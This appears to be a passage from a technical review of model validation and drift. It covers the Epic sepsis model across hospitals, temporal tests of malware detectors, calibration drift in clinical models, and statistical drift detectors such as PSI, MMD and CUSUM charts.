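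Even if each site sets its own threshold, reaching the same sensitivity takes much more work at some hospitals than at others. To catch 60% of cases, staff at Michigan have to assess about 188 of every 1,000 patients, and staff at MetroHealth about 50. A rapid-response team that could handle MetroHealth's alerts might be overwhelmed by Michigan's.

Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested that threshold with the untuned version 2 at three hospitals near Boston. The model caught 62% of cases, with six false alerts for every correct one. Its AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four tuned systems. Tuning therefore can't explain all of version 2's improvement, though it may still help, since nobody ran tuned and untuned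 copies on the same patients.

The same threshold can also give different results in two studies of one hospital. Patel and colleagues note that version 1, at a threshold of 6, had a positive predictive value of 12% in one study and 8% in another. Both studies took place at Michigan, although Patel and colleagues present the difference as one between sites. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays in the first study and 4.9% in the second. With the first study's sensitivity and specificity, that change alone would lower the positive predictive value from 12% to 9%.

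### How the definition of sepsis moves the result

Dutta and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the definition of sepsis. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians, then identified the sepsis cases using three definitions. They had tuned the model on Sepsis-3, which is common in research. SEP-1 is used for hospital quality reporting in the United States. The Adult Sepsis Event is a surveillance definition that requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure.

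| Definition | Sepsis cases | Share of encounters | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

All three rows use the same model, patients and scores, but the AUROC varies by 0.09, almost as much as it did between the four health systems. Two hospitals with equally good models and similar patients could report AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94 only because their analysts used different definitions.

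The model also does best under a different definition on each of the two measures. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the precision-recall figure. But a model with no predictive ability would score 0.029 on that measure under Sepsis-3 and 0.012 under SEP-1. The model scored about 8 times these baselines for Sepsis-3 and 13 times for SEP-1. Its high AUROC for SEP-1 may reflect that definition's reliance on abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, which the model receives as inputs.

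None of the three definitions establishes when treatment should begin. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Version 2's median warning time at the four health systems ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that onset, so some of its correct alerts probably came after many clinicians would have started treatment.

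### Counting patients or counting alerts

The unit of analysis can affect measured accuracy more than the site does. Analysts usually keep one score per patient. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This discards earlier false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so the model has less time to raise a false alert about them.

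They then repeated the analysis for each hour of a stay, taking the highest score of the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC was 0.53 because early false alerts had muted later correct ones.

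Other hourly or per-score results are better. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. The Boston preprint used an untuned model and compared patients at the same hour of their stay. That comparison probably made the task harder, because 72% of sepsis cases there began in the first 12 hours, and a model that just gives higher scores to new arrivals does well when all hours are mixed.

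The time window for counting an alert as correct has a similar effect. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 encounters in Houston. Its positive predictive value was 7.6% when counting sepsis within six hours of an alert and 31.4% when counting sepsis at any time during the stay. However, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

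### Which difference between the sites mattered

External validation measures a loss of accuracy without identifying its cause. Wong and colleagues offer three explanations for the differences in accuracy among the four health systems they studied. Sepsis that starts before a patient arrives may be easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital. Large referral centres treat more complicated patients. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they run blood counts.

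All of these explanations are plausible, but four sites are too few to show which is right. The two systems that contributed only referral centres, Michigan and Oregon, also had more sepsis, longer stays and a smaller share of cases that began in the emergency department. Any one of these differences would fit the four AUROCs about equally well.

Ostermayer and colleagues, who tested the model in Houston, suggest that racial differences most likely contributed to its poor results, since 59% of their patients with or without sepsis were Hispanic. But they did not compare the model's accuracy between racial groups. Wong and colleagues did so for version 2, and found no major differences apart from those that tracked the groups' sepsis rates.

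Results for each department would help narrow down the cause. If Emory did better than Michigan only because more of its cases began in the emergency department, the model should be about equally accurate in the two emergency departments. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Those differences are as large as the ones between health systems, even though all the departments used the same model, records software and definition of sepsis.

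### Models that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two sites and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Images contain many clues to their origin, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. These clues were useful for predicting pneumonia because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A program that rated every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without using any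 information from the lungs, would have had an AUROC of about 0.86 on the combined data.

That shortcut doesn't help when all the images come from one new hospital. To check that the model was using it, Zech and colleagues varied the training data so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. This raised the score on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Adding a second hospital to the training data can therefore make an internal test more misleading if the disease is much more common at one hospital than at the other.

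*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms. Accuracy fell at least slightly on outside data for 81% of them, and by 0.10 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 24%. These figures cover published research algorithms that had been tested externally, most of them now several years old, so the rate among current commercial products could be quite different.

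### Replacing external with local validation

An external test is also limited to the period its data cover. The Michigan researchers' data ended in October 2019. Six months later the hospital switched the alert off because of Covid-19, and even a perfect test of version 1 in 2019 could not have predicted that.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that good results at other sites don't establish that a model is reliable at the hospital about to use it. They propose that every site test the model on its own data before use, then regularly for as long as the model runs.

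The evidence on the Epic model supports the first half of this. A hospital that knew all four AUROCs for version 2 would still not know its own threshold to within 20 points. Patel and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to run such models silently before use and to budget for local validation and continued monitoring.

Some hospitals may lack the staff and data to test and tune a model locally. An editorial quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* warns that hospitals need data scientists for local tests, and that complex tools may make such tests impossible. For tuning version 2, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study, both critical access hospitals (a US category for small rural hospitals), had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half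 months. At that rate, each would need nearly three years to collect 35,000.

Small hospitals also have few cases to test on. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a hospital needs about 190 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. The system's two academic hospitals each saw that many in about 19 days on average. Each critical access hospital would need about 21 months, and the cause of the fall might be gone by then. Under SEP-1, the two small hospitals had only 19 cases between them, too few to estimate accuracy well at either one.

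Small hospitals could pool their data with similar hospitals, as Mass General Brigham did when it tuned one model for all nine of its hospitals. But most of the evidence about a small hospital would then still come from other hospitals, and the pooled average could hide a fault that affects only its own laboratory.

Labels are a problem at hospitals of any size. The Sepsis-3 label in these studies requires that doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed is labeled as not having it. An alert can also prompt doctors to place those orders, which can create a label that seems to confirm the alert. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical ones and the new alerts replaced old ones within the same workflow. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't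 rule out a small one.

Checking labels by hand is slow. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their definitions worked. Even if all 35 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 8%, which matters when only 3% of encounters involve sepsis.

Local tests have limits too. A hospital deciding which model to buy has no scores of its own yet, so it must rely on other hospitals' results, which it couldn't compare if each hospital chose its own definition and threshold. The 2026 study could compare four health systems only because they had agreed on Sepsis-3 and 60% sensitivity. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) take a less radical view in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They accept that accuracy varies with place and time, and want researchers to measure that variation across many sites as well as monitor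 models in use. For the Epic model, this would mean hospitals publishing their local results under a shared definition, so that a small hospital could look up results from hospitals with similar patients before running its own test.

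## Tests of unchanged models on later data

Researchers can measure how a model's accuracy changes over time by testing it on later data from the same site. They choose a cut-off date, train the model only on cases from before it, and then fix the model's weights and alert threshold. They divide the later cases into successive periods, score the model on each, and plot its accuracy against the time since the cut-off. The test can use archived data, so it costs much less than following a model in daily use.

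*Dyport*, a benchmark for programs that generate biomedical hypotheses, fixed every program's training data at 2015 and tested the programs on each year from 2016 to 2022. The performance of all of them gradually declined.

A model's accuracy on later data can fall because the model is getting older or because the cases are getting harder for any model. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% in its first year and 80% in its sixth. If a new model, trained on data from the fifth year, scores 82% in the sixth, then age explains only about 2 of the 10 points. *Better Call Graphs* (2025), a dataset of Android apps, shows signs of both effects. Classifiers did worse as the time between the training and test data grew, and recent apps were hard even for classifiers trained on apps of the same age.

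### Why random splits hide the effect

Developers more often test on a random part of their data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. If the data span three years, a model may classify a program from the first year after training on programs from the third, an advantage that no model in use has.

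The advantage is especially large for malware, which comes in families of close variants. Suppose a dataset contains four variants of one program. When cross-validation tests one of them, each of the other three has a 90% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that all three are missing is about 0.1% (0.1³). When a new family appears after training, the training data contains none of its variants.

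In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested two published malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors were DREBIN, a linear classifier, and MaMaDroid, a random forest based on which functions in an app call which others. The researchers scored both by F1, which combines positive predictive value (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS/(P + S) and is 1 for a perfect detector.

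| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the bottom row resembles real use. In the row above it, a detector can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use functions that Android added after the malware was written.

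Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malware and harmless apps in a test period must date from the same time, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. Breaking the last rule can hide drift. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in the random test and 0.96 on later apps. But a program that called every app malware would score 0.95 on such data, so a decline would barely show.

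They also condense each curve into one number, the area under time, which is roughly the average monthly score. It was 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a deep learning detector, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. For a detector that will be retrained every quarter, the start of the curve is therefore a better guide than the average. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, criticises earlier work for ignoring how many samples each period contains, since a plain average gives a month with 20 malicious programs the same weight as a month with 2,000.

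Splitting data by date also changes the amount available for training. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested programs that sort malware into families, and they did much worse on later samples than when the data was split at random. One program was right 11.5% of the time when the split fell at 2020 and 29.9% when it fell at 2022. The later split left more samples for training, so a shortage of training data, as well as the data's age, probably contributed to the poor result for 2020.

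### The finding that 91% of models degrade

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired each of four types of model with each of 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The 91% is the figure people quote most often about ageing models. The model types were ridge regression (a linear model), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. Fifteen of the datasets cover flight delays at US airports, 11 cover share prices, four cover waiting times at outpatient facilities, and two cover the weather in Basel.

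The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random start date and a random age, trained a model on the year before the start date, and compared its later error with its error at the start:

relative error = mean squared error at that age ÷ mean squared error at the start.

A ratio of 1 means no change. For every pair, they plotted the ratio against age and added curves for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Because the start dates varied, a single unusual year could not produce the whole pattern, as it could in a test with one cut-off date.

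The paper gives no cut-off for counting a pair as degraded, so the 91% could include slow increases in error that few users would notice. In one analysis, it treats a model as accurate as long as its error is less than double the original, but it shows the results for only two datasets. Doubling the error is also more serious for some models than for others. The study used models that at first explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in the outcome. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error lowers the share explained from 90% to 80% for the strongest models, but from 70% to 40% for the weakest.

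The 91% is also not an estimate of the share of deployed systems that will fail, because the 128 pairs were not a random sample of systems in use. Of the 32 datasets, 26 are about airports or shares. Airports have airlines and storms in common, and share prices tend to move together, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 128 independent tests. All the models predicted a number, had one year of training data and received no updates. Some of the share price results may be due to how random forests work. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price above the highest one it was trained on, and its error grows as the price rises beyond that. On the other hand, the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes, which probably made degradation look rarer than it is.

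Vela and colleagues conclude that model ageing is separate from data drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. This cannot be literally true, because a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y), changes. The researchers checked that the outcome showed no sudden jumps, but the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, can change while the outcome looks steady.

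The results do support the narrower claim that the same drift can harm one model's accuracy much more than another's. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate for several years. The amount of training data also mattered. A neural network trained on three months of weather had errors that rose and fell with the seasons, with higher peaks than one trained on a full year. Such a model may do badly at six months and well again at twelve, so a single test can mislead.

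### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

A model that outputs probabilities can become less well calibrated while still ranking patients well by risk. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) is the classic demonstration. It examined seven models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. The models were trained on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested on patients admitted over the following nine years.

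*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, which summarizes the study, reports that the AUROC stayed at about 0.75. But the models overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

A fall in prevalence alone can't explain that difference. Under pure label shift, the same correction, multiplying the odds by 0.79, would suit every model that was well calibrated at the start. If some models needed a larger correction than others, something else must have changed. The study found that the relations between the predictors and kidney injury changed at the same time as the models diverged.

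*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, also tests models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Random forests and neural networks again drifted less than most regressions, but one regression, which used an L2 penalty to keep coefficients small, did about as well as the random forest.

*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmission that had the opposite result. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The lower slopes may not be due to the models' age, since a model that fits its training data too closely has a slope below 1 from the first day. The veterans' hospitals also supplied national data, and flexible models may do worse with less data. Neither study is a sound basis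 for choosing a model type for its resistance to drift.

Calibration worsened much more for EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, than it did for kidney injury. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The predictions went from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. Because EuroSCORE rated later patients as riskier to operate on even though the death rate fell, a correction based on the patients' characteristics alone would have gone in the wrong direction.

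### Sensors, behaviour and physiology in glucose monitoring

In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) trained a model on readings from continuous glucose monitors, wearable sensors that estimate blood glucose every few minutes. The model was designed to warn adults with type 1 diabetes that their glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL within an hour. On people whose data were not used in training, it had an AUROC of 0.946, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Low glucose followed only 4.7% of readings, so about 22% of the model's warnings would be correct.

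For most of the study, the researchers simulated changes instead of waiting for them to happen. They altered the readings to imitate a faulty sensor, and selected periods in which people's glucose followed an unusual pattern.

| Change | How the study represented it | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Add 20 mg/dL to every reading | Misses many more lows, though AUROC barely changes |
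| Sensor becomes noisier | Add random errors of 5% to 20% | Many more false warnings |
| Person wears the sensor less | Select weeks with gaps in the data | Clear loss only when worn less than 10% of the time |
| Glucose runs high | Select three-day periods with a high average | Misses more lows |
| Glucose runs low | Select three-day periods with a low average | More false warnings |

The noise did so much damage because the model relies on how fast glucose is changing. At a true level of 100 mg/dL, a 5% error gives each reading a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 7.1 mg/dL, or 1.4 mg/dL per minute if they are five minutes apart. One of the study's two criteria for highly variable glucose is that this rate of change has a standard deviation above 1.2. Even a 5% error, the smallest amount of noise tested, would make a person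 with steady glucose meet that criterion, though not the other, which concerns the spread of the readings themselves.

Behaviour and physiology are harder to separate. Some people eat more carbohydrate before a busy day to avoid low glucose, and stress hormones can also raise it. Leung and colleagues put both cases in the same high-glucose group, so their results can't show which is worse for the model. Separating them would require a record of meals, insulin, illness and stress. Telling either from a sensor fault is easier, because a finger-prick test measures glucose independently. If the sensor reads 120 and the finger-prick test reads 100, the sensor is probably wrong.

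Leung and colleagues regard sensor errors as concept drift that calls for retraining. If the error is a constant offset, subtracting it from the readings would be simpler and would avoid fitting the model to a faulty sensor.

In these simulations, the researchers treated the original readings as the true glucose levels. A test on later data usually has no such reference, because the same sensor supplies both the model's inputs and the outcomes used to score it. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, a true level of 60 is recorded as 80, and the test doesn't count a failure to predict that low as an error. Measured sensitivity could therefore stay the same while the wearer has dangerous lows without a warning.

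One supplementary experiment tested the model on data collected up to 150 days after training. Its performance declined gradually and only slightly. The data come from a single trial that used an old generation of sensor, so they can't show what happens when people switch to a new device.

### Malware, where opponents change the data

Malware authors rewrite their programs to get past detectors. For example, the Android malware SoumniBot disguises its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Many detectors take their inputs from this file.

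In *LAMDA*, the longest of the recent tests, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held back the last month of each year to test the detectors on data with little drift. The table gives the averages for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model that had the highest F1 score at the start.

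| | Held-back months of 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Share of malware missed | 2% | 51% | 64% |
| Share of harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The detector flagged fewer apps over time, both malicious and benign. It missed more malware in 2018–25 than in 2016–17 even though its AUROC was slightly higher, which suggests that some of the later loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A lower threshold would have caught more malware but raised more false alarms, and no change of threshold could have restored the AUROC to 0.996.

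The F1 score fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute these changes to stronger and weaker drift. But they had trouble finding enough malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and the F1 score falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector is equally good. A detector that catches half of all malware and flags 2% of harmless apps scores 0.66 when half of the apps are malware and 0.53 when 5% are. Rarer malware can't explain the whole decline, because the share of malware missed does not depend on how common malware is. But it does make the rises and falls in the F1 score hard to interpret. *Better Call Graphs* has the same problem, because harmless apps make up 85% of its test data for one half-year and 33% for the next.

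The labels are also less certain for recent apps. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that such verdicts take about a year to settle, and ended their own data early for that reason. LAMDA was published in May 2025 and includes apps from that year, so their labels had less than a year to settle. If no antivirus program had yet flagged a new piece of malware, the dataset lists it as harmless, and a detector that misses it is scored as correct.

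Other datasets give very different rates of decline. When Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on API Graph, an older Android collection, LightGBM fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed at 0.68. In *Moirae* (2026), an Android detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62% on those from 2021. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a Windows detector's F1 score fell from 0.948 in mid-2023 to 0.905 in the second half of 2024. Both papers present a competing system, whose developers had little reason to optimize the older detectors. Performance declined in all these tests, and *McNdroid* (2026), another Android benchmark covering 12 years, also finds a decline. But nobody could use these numbers to predict how long a new detector will stay accurate.

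An archive may also make a detector look more durable than it would be in use. The archived malware evolved to evade the products of its day, not the detector under test. If millions of phones ran that detector, malware writers could buy one of those phones and keep altering their programs until the detector raised no alarm.

### Language models and the date of their knowledge

This kind of test requires that the model have no information from the test period, and systems built on large pre-trained models often fail to meet that condition. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a detector that kept its detection rate for nine months without retraining, but its underlying models were trained on data that extended past those nine months. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a clean test would need malware from after the models' release. With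 its threshold unchanged, the same detector missed 45% of the malware from another collection.

*Moirae* uses AI agents that had no training on the test apps. Its accuracy stayed between 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, while the older detectors declined. The same doubt applies to this result, because the models behind the agents are probably newer than the apps and may have learned from published descriptions of the malware.

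In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers adapted small language models to radiology reports from 2017 and tested them, unchanged, on reports from 2018 to 2022 in overlapping 90-day windows. Over those years the patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, and the reports' length and vocabulary all changed. With ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B, which has about a billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between windows. Gemma-3-4B, about four times as large, averaged 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.06. A training method that also used the radiologists' written conclusions raised the averages to 0.75 and 0.89 and made the scores slightly steadier.

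These figures measure how much the scores varied, not whether they declined with age. Some of the variation is chance, because a 90-day window may contain few fractures. Only the fine-tuning was frozen in 2017. Google released the Gemma 3 models in 2025, so their general knowledge of language was newer than every report in the test.

People who use a language model through a provider's website or interface face two separate risks. They may ask about events, products or laws newer than the training data, or the provider may change the model without changing its name. If the provider changes the model, a curve of its accuracy over time does not measure how an unchanged model ages.

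A user can tell the two apart by putting two sets of questions to both the hosted model and a copy with fixed weights, such as an open model on the user's own computer.

| | Questions with old, settled answers | Questions about recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with fixed weights | Score should stay the same | Score falls as the world changes |
| Hosted model | Score changes if the provider alters the model | Both effects mixed |

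Suppose the hosted model answers 80% of 500 settled questions correctly in January and 74% in July. New facts can't explain the drop because the answers have not changed, and chance alone would rarely produce one this large, so the user has reason to suspect that the model was altered. If the provider has also added newer text to the training data, the score on recent questions may rise by 6 points over the same months, and an average over all the questions would then show no change.

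The settings and the grading must also stay fixed. A new instruction from the user's company can lower the score, and if the grader is itself a hosted language model, a change in that model can too. The safest course is to keep the original answers and regrade them with the current grader. If the January answers now score 74% too, the grader has changed.

### Changed labels and absent users

The same check works for human labels. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, point out that the definitions pathologists use to grade and stage tumours keep changing. Suppose a frozen model classifies 100 tumours as high-grade and pathologists agree about 90 of them. If pathologists then move 20 of those 90 to a lower grade under revised criteria, the model's positive predictive value falls from 90% to 70%, although the slides look the same.

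Whether the model has become worse depends on why the labels changed, which a plot of accuracy against time doesn't show. If the hospital now treats patients according to the new criteria, the model gives wrong answers for current practice and needs an update. If the labels changed only because a new team records grades less carefully, the model may be as accurate as before. Experts can tell the two cases apart by grading a sample of old and new slides under both sets of criteria, without knowing which period each slide comes from.

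In most of these tests, nobody was using the model. In the kidney study, the veterans' doctors didn't see the seven models' predictions, so the results can't show whether an overestimated risk would have led to needless treatment or whether doctors would have learned to discount it. Yousef and colleagues make the same point about silent trials, in which a model runs on live cases with its output hidden. These trials can reveal technical faults and errors in diagnosis, but not how seeing the output would affect decisions, workload or patients.

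Using a model can also change the outcomes it is tested against. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are at risk of kidney injury, and 40 of them would develop one without intervention. If doctors prevent half of those injuries, the records will show 20 correct warnings instead of 40. The model's positive predictive value would appear to fall from 40% to 20% because its warnings helped patients. Archived data from before the model's release do not show this effect.

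## Experiments with drift alarms and model updates

A test on archived data shows how much accuracy a model has lost, but only once the outcomes are known. A drift detector is meant to raise an alarm sooner by comparing recent inputs or predictions with reference data. To test detectors, researchers alter the data or replay records from a period in which they know something changed, and check whether the alarm goes off. Some then update the model and measure whether this helps.

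### Tests on one input at a time

The simplest detectors check each input separately. Suppose that a hospital validated a model on patients of certain ages, and that its patients have since become older. The population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to monitor credit scores, adds up one term for each age band:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share ÷ reference share).

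| Age | Reference share | Recent share | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln 0.50 = 0.069 |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 35% | −0.05 × ln 0.875 = 0.007 |
| 65 and over | 40% | 55% | 0.15 × ln 1.375 = 0.048 |
| PSI | | | 0.124 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this one is moderate. The rule does not account for sample size. With ten bands and 100 patients in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

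The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, does take sample size into account. Here, 60% of the reference patients and 45% of the recent ones are under 65, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 100 patients in each period, the gap would have to reach 19 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 200 in each, 14 points would be enough, so the 15-point gap would set off an alarm.

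False alarms add up when a hospital tests many inputs, just as they do when it repeats one test every month. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) monitors 34 inputs of a sepsis model and therefore divides the permitted false alarm rate among the tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 500 patients in each period and an overall rate of 5%, the correction raises the gap needed for an alarm on a single input from 8.6 to 12 points.

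Tests that check each input separately also miss changes in how the inputs are related. If a software fault attached blood results to the wrong patients, the distribution of each result would stay the same, so no test on a single input would detect the fault.

### Tests on whole records

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives each pair of cases a similarity, commonly 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The analyst averages these similarities within the reference data, within the recent data, and between the two:

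MMD² = average within reference + average within recent − 2 × average between.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. With averages of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.45, the result is 0.12. Because the kernel compares whole records, MMD can detect the mixed-up blood results.

A permutation test checks whether a statistic of 0.12 is larger than chance would produce. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) took 200 reference X-rays and 200 recent ones, shuffled all 400 into two random groups, and recalculated the statistic. They did the shuffle and recalculation 999 times for each test. If nine of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 1%.

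Images have too many pixels for this to work well directly, so analysts first condense each image into a shorter list of features. Badea and colleagues summarise an early comparison of detectors, *Failing Loudly* (2019), in which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton found that the chance of detecting a shift depends on the kind of shift, how the data are represented and the number of dimensions.

Another option is to run the same tests on the model's predictions, a method called black box shift detection. This is convenient because a model that takes in a million pixels may output only a dozen probabilities. It also ignores changes in parts of the input that the model doesn't use. But like any test that doesn't use outcomes, it misses a pure concept shift.

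### Cumulative-sum charts

Tests that compare two batches can miss a small but persistent change, because it may never be large enough in any single batch to trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence from one case to the next. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such charts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* to monitor two commercial programs that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays.

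For each abnormality, they first estimated how likely the program was to report it in a patient of a given age and sex. Each new image then adds a score that compares the hypothesis that the odds of a positive report have doubled with the hypothesis that they are unchanged. If the estimated probability is p, a positive report adds ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)] and a negative one adds ln[1 ÷ (1 + p)].

With p = 0.10, a positive report adds 0.60 to the sum and a negative one subtracts 0.095. As long as the program reports the abnormality in 10% of images, the sum tends to fall, and the standard form of the chart resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the odds double, 18% of reports are positive and the sum rises by an average of 0.031 per image, so it would take about 130 images to reach an alarm limit of 4.

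A second chart tests for a halving of the odds. For each abnormality, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 sequences without drift and chose limits that about 5% of them crossed.

### Reference data, windows and thresholds

The reference data should resemble the data on which the hospital judged the model good enough. They should also cover a full year, because a detector with only summer patients as its reference may raise an alarm every winter. Some systems compare each month with the one before, but this can miss a slow change because each monthly step may be too small to notice.

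A longer window contains more cases and so reveals smaller changes, but it reveals them later. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths in Toronto hospitals. They used a 14-day window because the average stay was just under two weeks, and they moved it forward one day at a time, so each window shared 13 days with the one before.

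Permutations or simulations can set the thresholds, but the best check is to run the detector on real data from a stable period and count the alarms. A daily test at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and one at the 1% level about four. With overlapping windows, these tend to cluster. If nobody has time to investigate that many alarms, staff will probably start to ignore them.

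### Chest X-rays and the arrival of Covid-19

Covid-19 provided a real change with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the disease reached a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their classifier's average AUROC across 14 conditions barely changed during the first wave, so accuracy alone did not reveal the new disease. An MMD test on image features and predictions together detected the change, and later the end of the wave, though with a delay.

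Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy. Their result also shows the weakness of input monitoring, because the alarm went off without any measured loss of accuracy. The classifier was not built to recognise Covid-19, and it apparently continued to rank patients well for the conditions it covered. The alarm would still have been useful if it had led the hospital to ask whether the classifier should cover Covid-19 too.

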